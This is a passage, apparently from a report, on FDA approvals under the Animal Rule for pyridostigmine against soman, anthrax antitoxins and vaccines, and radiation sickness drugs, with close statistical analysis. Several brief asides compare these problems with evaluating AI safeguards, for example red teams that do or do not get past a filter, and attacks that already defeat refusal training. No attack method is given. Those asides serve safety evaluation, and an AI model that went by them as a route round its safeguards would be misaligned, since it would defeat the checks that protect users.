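If this explanation is correct, inhibiting the blood enzyme carboxylesterase in rats should reveal the benefit of pyridostigmine. Investigators gave rats a carboxylesterase inhibitor, then pyridostigmine and follow-up treatment, and the LD50 rose to 8.5 times that of untreated controls. If the ratio had stayed near 1.4, that would have been strong evidence against the explanation.

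People have little or no carboxylesterase in their blood, so Temple concluded in his 2003 memorandum that they would probably respond more like monkeys and guinea pigs than like rats or rabbits. He also noted some disagreement within the agency about whether the data met the rule's expectations.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

Species differ in so many ways that anyone who looks long enough will find some trait that separates the animals a drug helped from those it did not. An explanation found this way only redescribes the results. A company could use such an explanation to excuse almost any failure, so it has a strong incentive to look for one.

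The carboxylesterase explanation is stronger. The rat experiment changed the supposed cause within a single species, so differences between rats and monkeys in size, diet or anything else could not explain the result. Scientists could also measure the enzyme in human blood without poisoning anyone. If human levels had been as high as those in rats, the same reasoning would have counted against the drug. The human measurement partly answers Leber because it is direct evidence about which animal better predicts the drug's effect in people, though it is still not an observation of people surviving soman.

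However, the FDA reported the 8.5-fold increase relative to untreated rats, not enzyme-blocked rats given only the follow-up treatment, so the figure does not isolate pyridostigmine's contribution. The 2003 label lists atropine as the follow-up treatment, whereas the FDA's *Pyridostigmine Bromide Extended-Release Tablets* (2026) lists atropine and pralidoxime. The experiment also did not include rabbits. Temple applied the enzyme explanation to them too, but the label gives it only for rats and mice.

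The blood enzyme does not explain everything either, since 8.5 is much closer to the guinea pig results than to the monkeys' 40. Part of the remaining difference may come from aging. The bond between soman and acetylcholinesterase ages in about one minute in marmosets, compared with eight in guinea pigs and nine in rats. Pretreatment should matter most where pralidoxime has the least time to work, and people fall between marmosets and rodents on this measure. A fair guess for humans would therefore be between 4-fold and 40-fold, which is a wide range when the target is 5. The Animal Rule requires only that a benefit be reasonably likely, so the FDA did not have to predict its size.

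Some scientists also doubt the accepted account of how pyridostigmine protects. In several animal studies, protection did not match how much acetylcholinesterase the drug had occupied or how quickly the enzyme recovered. Researchers have suggested that the drug may also make the muscles less sensitive to acetylcholine. The explanation for the species difference could still be right, because carboxylesterase would remove soman from a rat's blood however the drug worked. The doubt matters more for the human dose. The military chose 30 mg every eight hours because it generally keeps 20 to 40 percent of the enzyme occupied, so the measurement that Leber and Temple had both rejected as proof of benefit still helped to set the dose. The drug's effect on the enzyme also varies between people. In one study, a single dose blocked 18 percent of the enzyme in some volunteers and 57 percent in others.

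There is a little direct human evidence. Investigators once gave volunteers very small amounts of soman, and those who had taken pyridostigmine beforehand had the same symptoms as the others, or fewer. The doses were too small to show whether the drug saves lives, and the Pentagon itself told the FDA in 1997 that tests with sublethal doses would be uninformative.

AI developers will meet the same problem when their tests disagree. Suppose one red team fails to get past a filter and another succeeds, and the developer says the second team had knowledge that real attackers lack. The developer could test this by giving the first team the same knowledge and seeing whether it gets through. If it does, the knowledge probably made the difference, but the developer would still need to find out how many potential attackers have it. Without both steps, a reviewer has little reason to dismiss the second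 team's success.

### Limits on the label

The animals in these studies benefited from pyridostigmine only if they received atropine and pralidoxime after the soman. The label therefore warns that the drug does not protect on its own, and that a soldier's main defense is a mask and protective clothing. The FDA approved the drug only for military use.

Timing matters just as much. A soldier must start the tablets at least several hours before exposure, so that the drug has time to occupy enough of the enzyme, and must stop at the first sign of poisoning. Someone who takes a tablet when the gas alarm sounds is adding a second inhibitor of the enzyme to the nerve agent. The FDA does not expect the drug to work then, and warns that it may worsen the effects of a dose of soman that would not have been lethal. The drug's success therefore depends on commanders who anticipate the attack and on training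 soldiers not to take a tablet when they hear the alarm, as they naturally would.

Animal studies also have to test the nerve agent that soldiers are likely to face. Pyridostigmine is approved only for soman, because the bonds that other nerve agents form take longer to become permanent, so antidotes usually have time to act. Against VX, one dose of pyridostigmine lowered the antidotes' protective ratio in guinea pigs from 58.8 to 47, which is still ample. In mice, the ratio fell from 7.8 to 6.0 after one dose and to 3.9 after two, which is below the military's target. GulfLINK found no comparable primate studies for VX or sarin. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has accused the Pentagon of covering up such findings, citing an August 1990 Army paper that reported reduced protection against VX. The Gulf War waiver came five months after that paper. The FDA's reviewers had described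 the drug's purpose as protection against organophosphorus nerve agents in general.

### Safety and the Gulf War illnesses

When it announced the approval, the FDA (2003) based its safety assessment on decades of use in myasthenia gravis, along with several trials and other experience that the Army had submitted. The safety case also involved extrapolation, from sick people to healthy ones. Patients usually take far more than the soldiers' 90 mg a day, but the disease destroys the receptors through which acetylcholine acts on muscle, so a drug that brings patients closer to normal pushes healthy people away from it. GulfLINK compares this to insulin, since a dose that a person with severe diabetes needs could kill somebody else.

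The label reports one controlled trial in healthy volunteers, in which 60 people took the drug for 21 days and 30 took a placebo. By the arithmetic behind the FDA's rough minimum of 300 volunteers, if none of the 60 had a particular reaction, that would rule out only a rate of about 5 percent or more. A trial of this size can therefore easily miss a harm that affects one person in fifty. The trial was also too short to detect an illness that appears months later.

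Many veterans came home from the Gulf with symptoms doctors could not explain, and some blamed the tablets. On the day of the approval, CBS News' *Protecting The Troops With PB* cited RAND's conclusion that the drug could not be excluded as a contributor. In 2008, a committee established by Congress estimated that about a quarter of the 697,000 veterans were ill, and named pyridostigmine and pesticides as contributing causes. In 2010, however, a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed that evidence and found the human studies insufficient to establish that any specific drug or toxin, alone or in combination, had caused the illness.

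The second finding does not show that the drug is safe, only that there was insufficient evidence of harm. It would be easier to decide between the two reviews if the military had recorded who took how many tablets, and when. A presidential committee noted in 1996 that there was little chance of reconstructing those records. Without them, the military lost most of what it could have learned about safety from the largest group of healthy users anyone was likely to see.

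Approval did not change these risks but, as Aebersold observes, it lets commanders order troops to take a drug without seeking the informed consent that an investigational drug requires.

### The once-a-day version

On October 4, 2024, the FDA approved a once-daily, 105 mg extended-release tablet for soldiers. The aim was to get more troops to take the drug as directed, according to *FDA Approves New Drug Application for DOD's Pyridostigmine Bromide Extended-release Program* (2024), an announcement from JPEO-CBRND, the Pentagon office that develops such products.

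For effectiveness, the new label cites the same studies in monkeys, guinea pigs and rats as the old one. Blood levels link those studies to the new product, since one new tablet a day gives people a total exposure comparable to that from three old ones. This approach is sensible because repeating the soman experiments would have killed more monkeys to answer a question that volunteers could answer safely. However, any error in the original inference from monkeys to people carries over to the new product.

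The tests in volunteers also showed that people absorbed less than a third as much of the drug on an empty stomach as they did with a large, fatty meal. Under the label, which the FDA last revised in May 2026, soldiers should take the tablet with a meal of about 650 calories, 40 percent from fat, or with a larger and fattier one. Troops expecting a chemical attack may not always be able to eat such a meal.

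## Showing that a treatment adds something: anthrax antitoxins and vaccines

Investigators could easily see what pyridostigmine added to the antidotes soldiers already carried, because the antidotes alone did little against soman. An added benefit is harder to show with anthrax, because prompt antibiotics save nearly every infected animal and leave almost no deaths for a second drug to prevent. The FDA faced this problem with raxibacumab, an antitoxin it approved in December 2012. Three years earlier, most members of an advisory committee had accepted that the animal results would carry over to people, but most also wanted evidence that the drug added something to antibiotics.

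### Raxibacumab on its own

Anthrax bacteria do most of their damage through a toxin. One of its components, protective antigen, attaches to the body's cells and lets the other two components in. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but have no effect on toxin already in the blood. Raxibacumab is an antibody that binds protective antigen and so keeps the toxin out of cells. Tsai and Morris (2015), in *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*, cite the 2001 letter attacks as evidence that patients need such a drug. In those attacks, 11 people developed inhalational anthrax, and five died despite intensive care and several antibiotics.

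The developer, Human Genome Sciences, tested raxibacumab in rabbits and cynomolgus monkeys. Investigators randomly assigned the animals to the drug or a placebo and exposed them to about 200 times the median lethal dose (LD50) of airborne spores. They began treatment once an animal showed signs of disease, which in rabbits meant a sustained rise in temperature or protective antigen in the blood. In monkeys they used only the blood test, because a monkey's temperature varies so much over the day that an early fever is hard to spot. Treatment began on average 28 hours after exposure in rabbits and 42 hours in monkeys, according to the label text on DrugCentral.

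At the dose later approved, 44 percent of the rabbits and 64 percent of the monkeys survived, while every animal on placebo died. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce differences this large (p = 0.0029 for rabbits and p = 0.0007 for monkeys).

A doctor who had antibiotics would never treat anthrax with raxibacumab alone. The company therefore ran two more studies, with 40 rabbits and 28 monkeys, in which every animal in the main comparison received an antibiotic and half also received raxibacumab. It designed them to check that the antitoxin did not interfere with the antibiotic. For the rabbits, *A Review of the Efficacy of FDA-Approved B. anthracis Anti-Toxin Agents* gives a relative risk of death of 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 14.90. One rabbit died in each group of 20. The result is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in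 deaths, and even a perfect antitoxin could have saved only one more rabbit.

### The 2009 committee

The FDA's Anti-Infective Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in October 2009. FDA inspections had just cast doubt on the laboratory measurements of drug concentrations, so the agency told the committee to leave those data and the human dose out of the discussion. The agency also shelved the vote on approval, according to BioWorld's report from the meeting.

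The committee first voted on whether the animal studies predicted how people with inhalational anthrax would respond to raxibacumab. Sixteen members said yes, seven said no and one abstained. The split may overstate the disagreement. Aebersold, who had worked at the FDA, reports a member's remark that people on both sides often had the same reasons and concerns. Several who voted yes took the question to be about raxibacumab alone. Members on both sides wanted studies in which antibiotics did not save every animal.

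Members voted 10 to 11, with three abstentions, on whether the studies showed that raxibacumab would not weaken antibiotics. One member objected that the combination studies had no group on raxibacumab alone. Another thought the antibiotic doses were so high that they could have hidden a harmful interaction. Aebersold considers the second criticism mistaken, because the company had chosen a dose that gave rabbits about the same exposure as patients get. The company could not defend its choice at the meeting because the FDA had excluded the concentration data.

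The committee then voted 17 to 6, with one abstention, that the FDA should ask for evidence that raxibacumab contributed something beyond the antibiotic.

The committee also discussed the unexpected finding that treated animals that died had more frequent and more severe brain lesions than placebo animals that died. In the combination studies, only one rabbit and one monkey given both drugs died, but both had severe brain lesions. The drug might have harmed the brain. It might instead have protected the rest of the body but not the brain, since raxibacumab does not cross an intact blood-brain barrier. The treated animals that died had also lived longer than the placebo animals, which gave the infection more time to damage the brain. Comparing only the animals that died cannot separate these explanations, because treatment changes which animals die and when. One committee member pointed out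 that investigators would have to examine the survivors' brains too. The company spent part of the next two years on pathology studies of this question.

In November 2009 the FDA asked the company for more information instead of approving the drug. Aebersold thinks this was unfair. The agency had agreed to the design of the combination studies in advance, and the question of added benefit had come up at an FDA workshop in 2004. The agency also had a pilot study showing that the antibiotic alone was very effective in rabbits, so anyone could have foreseen that the main study could not detect an added benefit. In addition, the Animal Rule does not require a new product to improve on existing ones.

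He is right about the timing, but the committee's question was still a good one. A drug that replaces antibiotics when they run out or fail only needs to work alone. A drug taken on top of antibiotics exposes patients to a second set of side effects, so it is fair to ask what benefit it adds. Tsai and Morris estimate that the extra studies, including the work on the brain lesions, took two years and cost more than $10 million.

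### Where the figure of 400 animals comes from

The statistician on the committee calculated that it would take about 400 animals to tell 95 percent survival from 85 percent, and he thought a study of that size was a nonstarter. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a similar figure. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the survival rates and *p̄* is their average, each group needs

*n* = [*a*√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

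Here *a* is 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 0.05. The value of *b* depends on the study's power, the probability that the study will detect the difference if it is real. It is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 1.28 for 90 percent.

With survival rates of 0.95 and 0.85, the first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.18, or 0.83, and at 80 percent power the second is 0.84 × √0.175, or 0.35. The square of their sum is about 1.40. Dividing that by the square of the difference in survival, 0.1², gives 140 animals per group, or 280 in all. At 90 percent power the study needs 187 per group, or 374 in all, and a common correction for small samples raises the total to a little over 400. The statistician probably assumed 90 percent power.

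It is hard to show that an added drug helps when the antibiotic alone works so well. If the antibiotic saves 95 percent of the animals, an additional drug can improve survival by at most 5 percentage points. By the same formula, even if adding the drug saved every animal, a study would need about 150 animals per group to have 80 percent power to detect the improvement.

### Treating the rabbits late

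The company delayed treatment so that fewer rabbits would survive on the antibiotic alone. Corey, Migone and colleagues (2013), in *Bacillus anthracis Protective Antigen Kinetics*, describe how the company exposed 180 rabbits to spores and left them untreated for 84 hours, by which time 104 had died. Investigators randomly assigned the other 76 to the antibiotic levofloxacin with either raxibacumab or a placebo. They chose 84 hours so that survival on levofloxacin alone would be close to the 55 percent seen in the 2001 attacks. A lower dose of levofloxacin would also have reduced survival, but the rabbits would then have received less than patients do.

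With levofloxacin alone, 24 of 37 rabbits survived (65 percent), compared with 32 of 39 (82 percent) when raxibacumab was added. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0874; Tsai and Morris give 0.07). An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from survival 2 percentage points lower with raxibacumab to 37 points higher.

The study was too small for its purpose. If raxibacumab adds 17 percentage points, a study with 76 rabbits has only about a 40 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the company would have needed about 105 rabbits in each group. Because 58 percent died before treatment, it would have had to infect about 500 to have that many left.

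When the committee met again in November 2012, it voted 16 to 1, with one abstention, that raxibacumab with or without antibiotics was reasonably likely to benefit patients, and 18 to 0 that its benefits justified its risks (BioCentury, *FDA panel recommends raxibacumab for anthrax*, 2012). According to FDAnews' *AIDAC Recommends Approval of GSK's Anti-Anthrax Drug on Resubmission*, one member was concerned about the lack of statistical significance. A headline in the trade publication Pink Sheet said the committee had loosened the standard. FDA reviewers had emphasized the size of the effect rather than its statistical significance: 18 percent of the rabbits on both drugs died, compared with 35 percent of those on the antibiotic alone.

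The committee's decision seems defensible, because it did not have to judge the late-treatment study in isolation. Raxibacumab alone had saved animals of two species, with p-values far below 0.05, and it acts on the toxin that antibiotics leave behind. The remaining question was whether its benefit persisted when the animals also received an antibiotic, and a p-value of 0.09 in the expected direction is useful evidence on that, though it would be thin support for a drug with nothing else in its favor. Tsai and Morris write that the committee voted overwhelmingly that the late-treatment results demonstrated a clinical benefit for the combination. That is too strong. The question covered raxibacumab with or without antibiotics, so a member could have voted yes on the strength of the placebo studies. (Tsai worked for the federal agency that had supported the drug's development.)

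The 55 percent target is also uncertain. It comes from 11 patients, six of whom survived, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 83 percent. The patients were at different stages of the disease, too. All five who died had reached the final stage, and nobody has shown that antibiotics alone help at that stage.

An AI developer that adds a filter to a model already trained to refuse dangerous requests will have similar trouble showing what the filter contributes. If each observation is a red-team campaign that lasts weeks, running 280 of them would be as impractical as using 280 monkeys. The developer could do as the company did with the rabbits, starting with attacks that already get past the refusal training and counting how many the filter stops. The result would describe the filter's value only against those attacks, just as the rabbit result describes only animals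 still alive at 84 hours.

### Purchases before approval

The government bought raxibacumab while it was still unapproved. It ordered 20,000 treatment courses for the national emergency stockpile in June 2006, and the company began deliveries in February 2009, three months before applying for approval. The government ordered 45,000 more doses in July 2009. Sales to the stockpile were $180.2 million in 2009, the year the FDA declined to approve the drug, and $47.2 million in 2010.

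Aebersold concludes that the government had one standard for stockpiling and another for approval, and he is relieved that it did. The difference makes sense because a buyer for the stockpile wants to know whether the country would be better off with the drug than without it, and raxibacumab alone had already passed that test. It might also work where antibiotics fail, since it should act against resistant strains, although in 2009 the company had not tested any. Tsai and Morris expect an investigational drug to be difficult to deploy in an emergency, so approval still mattered.

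### Obiltoxaximab

In 2016 the FDA approved a second antibody against protective antigen, obiltoxaximab. The FDA's *Summary Review* shows that it posed the same difficulty as raxibacumab. Among infected animals given the approved dose of obiltoxaximab alone, 93 percent of rabbits survived in one study and 62 percent in another, as did between 31 and 47 percent of monkeys. At most 6 percent of the animals on placebo survived.

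Survival depended heavily on how sick the animals were when treatment began, so these figures don't show that raxibacumab, with 64 percent survival in monkeys, is the better drug. Another monkey study of obiltoxaximab found no significant benefit even at twice the approved dose. The FDA's reviewers thought this was probably because those monkeys already had unusually high levels of bacteria and toxin in their blood.

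Eight studies compared an antibiotic plus obiltoxaximab with the antibiotic alone. In four, the animals received less antibiotic than the equivalent of a human dose.

| Animals | Antibiotic dose | Start of treatment | Survived on both drugs | Survived on antibiotic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | Full | 9 hours after exposure | 8 of 9 | 4 of 12 |
| Rabbits | Full | 30 hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
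| Rabbits | Full | 72 hours | 9 of 11 | 7 of 9 |
| Rabbits | Full | 96 hours | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Rabbits (not randomized) | Reduced | About 30 hours | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Rabbits | Reduced | 72 hours | 23 of 34 | 22 of 38 |
| Monkeys | Reduced | About a day after toxin appeared | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Monkeys | Reduced | About a day after toxin appeared | 8 of 14 | 4 of 13 |

The FDA's statistician, Ling Lan, used the full-dose rabbit studies to explain why added benefit is hard to show. When treatment began at 30 hours, the antibiotic saved every rabbit. At 72 hours it saved 78 percent of those treated, but more than a third of all the rabbits had already died. At 96 hours it saved only 40 percent of those treated, and just 28 percent of the rabbits were still alive to be treated. Delaying treatment leaves more room for a second drug to improve survival, but fewer animals in which to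 show it. The 9-hour study avoided this problem because the rabbits received the antibiotic for only five days, and most of those that did not also receive the antitoxin died.

When Lan pooled the studies, obiltoxaximab added 2 percentage points to survival in rabbits on full doses of antibiotic, with a confidence interval from −10 to 53. It added 14 points in rabbits on reduced doses (−4 to 48) and 36 in monkeys on reduced doses (11 to 61). The benefit was therefore clearest in animals that had received less antibiotic than a patient would. Lan still judged that the studies together demonstrated an added benefit, while the medical reviewer, Elizabeth O'Shaughnessy, called the evidence limited. Both supported approval, and the agency based its finding of effectiveness on the comparisons with placebo. Weak evidence of added benefit had helped delay raxibacumab for three years, but obiltoxaximab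 was approved the year after its developer applied.

A third antitoxin, Anthrasil, made from the plasma of vaccinated people, followed the same pattern. According to *Current Status and Trends in Prophylaxis and Management of Anthrax Disease*, more than 88 percent of rabbits survived with or without it if treatment began within 60 hours. When treatment began later, the difference in its favor was substantial but not statistically significant.

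FDA reviewers counted seven cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, among 320 volunteers given obiltoxaximab, while the company had counted one. A risk of about 2 percent may be acceptable for a patient with anthrax but is hard to justify for a healthy person who can take an antibiotic instead. The FDA therefore approved the drug for prevention only when other treatments are unavailable or unsuitable. Raxibacumab has the same restriction.

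Adding one defense can weaken another. The anthrax vaccine works mainly by training the immune system to attack protective antigen, and an antitoxin might remove that antigen from the blood before the immune system responds. After approving the antitoxin raxibacumab, the FDA therefore required its manufacturer to study the antitoxin and vaccine together in volunteers.

### Approving a vaccine by the antibodies it produces

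People who have inhaled anthrax spores usually take antibiotics for 60 days, but some spores can survive longer than that and cause disease afterward. Vaccinating them at the start as well should give them antibodies of their own by the time the antibiotics end. BioThrax, a vaccine licensed in 1970 for use before exposure, received approval for this use after exposure in November 2015. It was the first vaccine approval under the Animal Rule (Beasley, Brasel and Comer, 2016, *First vaccine approval under the FDA Animal Rule*).

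Because the FDA accepts an immune response as the link between animals and people, the developer could base this approval on antibody levels, a method known as bridging. Investigators vaccinated rabbits and monkeys twice, diluting the vaccine by up to 256 times in the rabbit study. They diluted it because a study in which every animal survives cannot show how much antibody is enough. About ten weeks after the first dose, they measured how well each animal's blood neutralized anthrax toxin, then exposed the animal to 200 times the median lethal dose of spores. Every animal given the strongest dose survived, and survival fell as the vaccine became weaker.

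A logistic curve summarizes the results. If *P* is the probability that an animal survives and *x* is its antibody level, usually on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α* + *βx*.

With *α* and *β* estimated from the data, the equation gives the antibody level that corresponds to any chosen survival probability. The FDA regarded 70 percent survival as a reasonable benefit. At 70 percent, the left side equals 0.85, and the corresponding antibody level, relative to a reference serum, was 0.56 in rabbits and 0.29 in monkeys.

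Volunteers received three doses over four weeks, and investigators measured their antibodies on day 63, three days after a course of antibiotics would have ended. Finch, Dowling and colleagues (2022) report in *Bridging Animal and Human Data in Pursuit of Vaccine Licensure* that 82 percent of them reached the stricter rabbit standard, an antibody level of 0.56. In monkeys, that level corresponded to 88 percent survival.

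This does not mean that the vaccine would protect 82 percent of people, because a rabbit exactly at the threshold still has a 30 percent chance of dying. If everyone above the threshold had only a 70 percent chance of survival and everyone below it had none, the vaccine would save 0.82 × 0.70, or 57 percent. The curve would predict more than that, because many volunteers were well above the threshold and those below it would have some protection. Finch and colleagues describe a better summary, the average of each volunteer's chance of survival as read off the curve.

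Cyfendus, approved in 2023, is BioThrax with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so people need two doses instead of three. *A Phase 3, Randomized, Double-blind, Parallel-group Trial to Evaluate the Immunogenicity* (Akintunde, Drobic and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,862 adults to one vaccine or the other. On day 64, 64.4 percent of the Cyfendus group had reached the 0.56 threshold. The target was for the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 40 percent, and the trial met it easily. Cyfendus also had to be no more than 15 percentage points behind BioThrax in the share of people who reached the monkey threshold of 0.29, and it was about 20 points ahead.

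Cyfendus did better than BioThrax in the head-to-head comparison, even though its 64.4 percent is lower than the 82 percent reported earlier for BioThrax. BioThrax trailed by 20 points at the easier threshold, so it reached at most 80 percent there and cannot have reached 82 percent at the harder one in this trial. The share of people above a threshold evidently varies from trial to trial, which is a good reason to include the older vaccine in the same experiment. The preset floor of 40 percent was low. By the same pessimistic calculation as before, a vaccine that only just met it might save 28 percent of the people who depended on it.

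As with raxibacumab, the government did not plan to wait for approval. *Use of Anthrax Vaccine in the United States* (2019) reports that the government intended to add Cyfendus to the stockpile, and that health officials had already approached the FDA about using it in an emergency if BioThrax ran short.

### What the bridge assumes

Bridging assumes that the antibodies either protect the animals or reliably track whatever does. The evidence that antibodies protect is strong for anthrax, because antibodies transferred from vaccinated donors were enough to protect unvaccinated rabbits and monkeys. The evidence is less clear for Ebola. Finch and colleagues describe one vaccine for which transferred antibodies did not fully protect monkeys. Yet antibody levels predict survival in monkeys for several Ebola vaccines, and European regulators approved one of these without efficacy data from people.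 A marker that predicts protection without causing it can still be useful, but it may mislead if something else about the vaccine or the patient changes.

As with drug concentrations, the method also assumes that a given antibody level protects a person as well as it protects an animal. But rabbits need about twice as much antibody as monkeys for the same chance of survival. Using the rabbit threshold for people is cautious only if people do not need more antibody than rabbits do.

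The animals also received the vaccine before the spores, whereas patients would receive it afterward. Studies that gave animals the vaccine after the spores suggested that it added something to antibiotics. Investigators could not use these studies for the bridge from animals to humans, because infection also produces antibodies and the test could not distinguish them from those due to the vaccine. The approval therefore assumes that antibodies work as well against spores that have been in the lungs for two months as they do when present before exposure.

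The scores that AI developers report for their safeguards are also markers, but no comparable curve relates those scores to harm. A developer that sets a target of 95 or 99 percent therefore cannot say how much meeting it would reduce harm.

*A Lyophilizable Nanoparticle Anthrax Vaccine Targeting the Loop-Neutralizing Determinant in Protective Antigen* describes vaccinating rabbits with an experimental product and using an existing curve to estimate their survival from antibody levels, instead of running an exposure study. This is sensible early in development because it saves money and spares animals. But the vaccine directs the immune system at one small part of protective antigen, and Finch and colleagues warn that the right marker can differ between vaccines. Researchers would need to show that the curve also fits the new vaccine before anyone relied on it for an approval.

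## Setting the dose and the level of care: radiation sickness drugs

In the anthrax studies, antibiotics saved so many animals that it was hard to tell what the antitoxin added. The concern with radiation sickness drugs is instead that they may not work well without antibiotics and transfusions. The FDA has approved four of these drugs under the Animal Rule: filgrastim and pegfilgrastim in 2015, sargramostim in 2018 and romiplostim in 2021. Doctors already used all four for other conditions, so the agency could compare the results in monkeys with trials of the same drugs in people.

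### Why drugs for chemotherapy patients might help

A high dose of penetrating radiation to the whole body, usually received within minutes, causes acute radiation syndrome. Among other injuries, it damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so patients run short of neutrophils, the white cells that fight infection, and platelets, which stop bleeding. When it approved filgrastim, the FDA explained that the marrow recovers slowly and that patients remain at high risk of dying from infection or bleeding until it does.

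The four drugs treat only the marrow, but larger doses of radiation also damage the gut. In one set of monkey experiments, about 7.5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) killed half the animals within 60 days through marrow failure, while about 11.3 Gy killed half within 15 days through gut damage.

Many cancer drugs also suppress the marrow. Filgrastim is a manufactured version of the human protein that stimulates neutrophil production, and chemotherapy patients have taken it since 1991. In a trial of 210 people with lung cancer, described on the FDA-approved label, 40 percent of those on filgrastim developed a fever with a low neutrophil count, compared with 76 percent on placebo. Pegfilgrastim is the same protein with an attached polymer that makes it last longer in the body. In a trial of 928 people with breast cancer, it reduced the rate of the same complication from 17 to 1 percent.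 Sargramostim stimulates several kinds of white cell, and romiplostim raises platelet counts.

A drug that makes marrow cells multiply faster shortens the dangerous period after chemotherapy, and it should do the same after radiation if some marrow cells survive. But Marzella (2024), who works in the FDA division that reviews these drugs, writes in *Development of Drug Products for the Treatment of Acute Radiation Syndrome* that the agency generally cannot extrapolate fully from cancer patients, because their condition does not adequately reflect what radiation does to the body.

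The cancer trials also had different endpoints. In a leukemia trial, filgrastim reduced the duration of severe neutrophil shortage from 19 days to 14, but median survival was 380 days with the drug and 425 with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Leukemia kills many of these patients, so the trial could hardly show whether faster marrow recovery saves people whose only illness is radiation sickness, and that evidence had to come from animals.

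### The monkey studies

For each of the four drugs, the FDA required only one efficacy study in one species of monkey, although the Animal Rule normally calls for a second species. The agency accepted rhesus macaques alone for filgrastim and similar drugs because it also had data from cancer patients and from accident victims who had taken them.

| Drug | Radiation | First dose | Care | Alive at 60 days on the drug | Alive at 60 days on placebo |
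|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filgrastim | 7.4 Gy, expected to kill 50% | Next day | Fluids, antibiotics, transfusions | 19 of 24 (79%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Pegfilgrastim | 7.5 Gy, expected to kill 50% | Next day | Fluids, antibiotics, transfusions | 21 of 23 (91%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Sargramostim (smaller group) | Expected to kill 70–80% | 48 hours | No transfusions or individualized antibiotics | 11 of 18 (61%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

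The investigators planned to use 62 monkeys in the filgrastim study but stopped at 46 because an interim analysis had already established that the drug worked (p = 0.023). Stopping early spares animals, but it tends to exaggerate the effect, since a study is most likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in survival is 12 to 64 percentage points for filgrastim and 20 to 67 for pegfilgrastim, so the two studies don't show that one drug is better than the other.

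The main sargramostim experiment, reported in *Sargramostim (rhu GM-CSF) Improves Survival of Non-Human Primates* (2021), used 72 monkeys and a radiation dose expected to kill 50 to 60 percent. At any given time, treated monkeys died at 0.31 times the rate of the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.70). The group in the table was additional and exploratory.

Romiplostim's approval followed the same pattern. According to Marzella, a single monkey study showed that survival improved and platelet counts recovered, and trials in people with another platelet disorder supported it.

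Many later products depend on the same few original monkey studies, so an error in those studies would affect all of them. *Radiation emergency medical countermeasures* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists seven close copies of filgrastim or pegfilgrastim that the FDA has also approved for radiation sickness.

### From a monkey's dose to a person's

According to Marzella, a company can choose the human dose by matching the amount of drug in the blood or a measurable effect of the drug, such as the recovery of neutrophils. Amgen's filgrastim and pegfilgrastim show why both methods are useful.

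For filgrastim, the company compared total exposure, the area under the curve (AUC) of blood concentration over time. For a drug that the body removes at a constant rate relative to its concentration,

AUC = *F* × dose / *CL*,

where *F* is the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood and *CL* is the clearance, the volume of blood cleared of the drug per unit of time. Limited data suggested that 10 micrograms per kilogram gave irradiated monkeys about the same exposure as 5 micrograms per kilogram gave people. The FDA wanted human exposure to exceed the monkeys', because of the uncertainty in going from animals to people, and so the daily human dose is also 10.

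Doubling the filgrastim dose from 5 to 10 micrograms per kilogram should more than double the exposure, because neutrophils remove much of the drug by binding it, and they can bind only so much. When the dose in people rose a little over threefold, from 3.45 to 11.5 micrograms per kilogram, the peak concentration rose about twelvefold. Patients with few neutrophils also clear the drug more slowly. Irradiated patients on the approved dose should therefore have well over the monkeys' exposure, although this estimate rests on simulations because nobody has measured exposure in such patients.

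A margin like this is acceptable only if the higher dose is safe. Bone marrow transplant patients had received up to 138 micrograms per kilogram a day without toxic effects, and the benefit leveled off above about 10 micrograms per kilogram a day. If the drug had not been used in cancer patients for decades, the company would have had to establish the higher dose's safety in healthy volunteers.

The same method did not work for pegfilgrastim. The monkeys received 300 micrograms per kilogram twice, a week apart, whereas the usual human dose is 6 milligrams, or about 86 micrograms per kilogram for a 70-kilogram adult. On the pegfilgrastim label, the FDA acknowledges that the monkeys appear to have had greater exposure than people given 6 milligrams. The agency instead relied on models in which two 6-milligram doses a week apart reduced the duration of severe neutrophil shortage by a clinically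 relevant amount. Pegfilgrastim's human dose is therefore less directly linked to the animal results, even though its survival figures are more impressive.

Such models can also predict survival. In *Prediction of Survival Benefit of Filgrastim in Adult and Pediatric Patients*, Harrold, Olsson Gisleskog and colleagues (2020) built a model at Amgen that scales the relationships between drug exposure, neutrophil counts and survival from monkeys to adults and children. They used it to compare doses, starting times and lengths of treatment that nobody could compare in people. Data from cancer patients can check the predicted neutrophil counts, but the link between those counts and surviving radiation still rests on monkey data.

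That step may also fail when the radiation dose changes. According to *Radiomitigators*, a 2026 review, filgrastim and pegfilgrastim sped up neutrophil recovery in monkeys that received more than 10 Gy with a little marrow shielded, but did not significantly improve survival. This is likely because gut damage was killing the monkeys. The neutrophil count is a good guide to survival only while marrow failure is the main cause of death.

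### What the monkeys received besides the drug

Monkeys in the filgrastim and pegfilgrastim studies received intravenous fluids, antibiotics and blood transfusions as needed. Hospitals might run short of all three after a nuclear explosion. This care alone probably makes a large difference to survival. The irradiated monkeys in *Randomized comparison of single dose of recombinant human IL-12 versus placebo* (Gluzman-Poltorak, Mendonca and colleagues, 2014) received no such care, and only 11 percent of those on placebo survived 7 Gy. In the filgrastim study, 41 percent of the placebo group survived a slightly higher dose. The comparison is rough, because the experiments were separate and may have differed in other ways.

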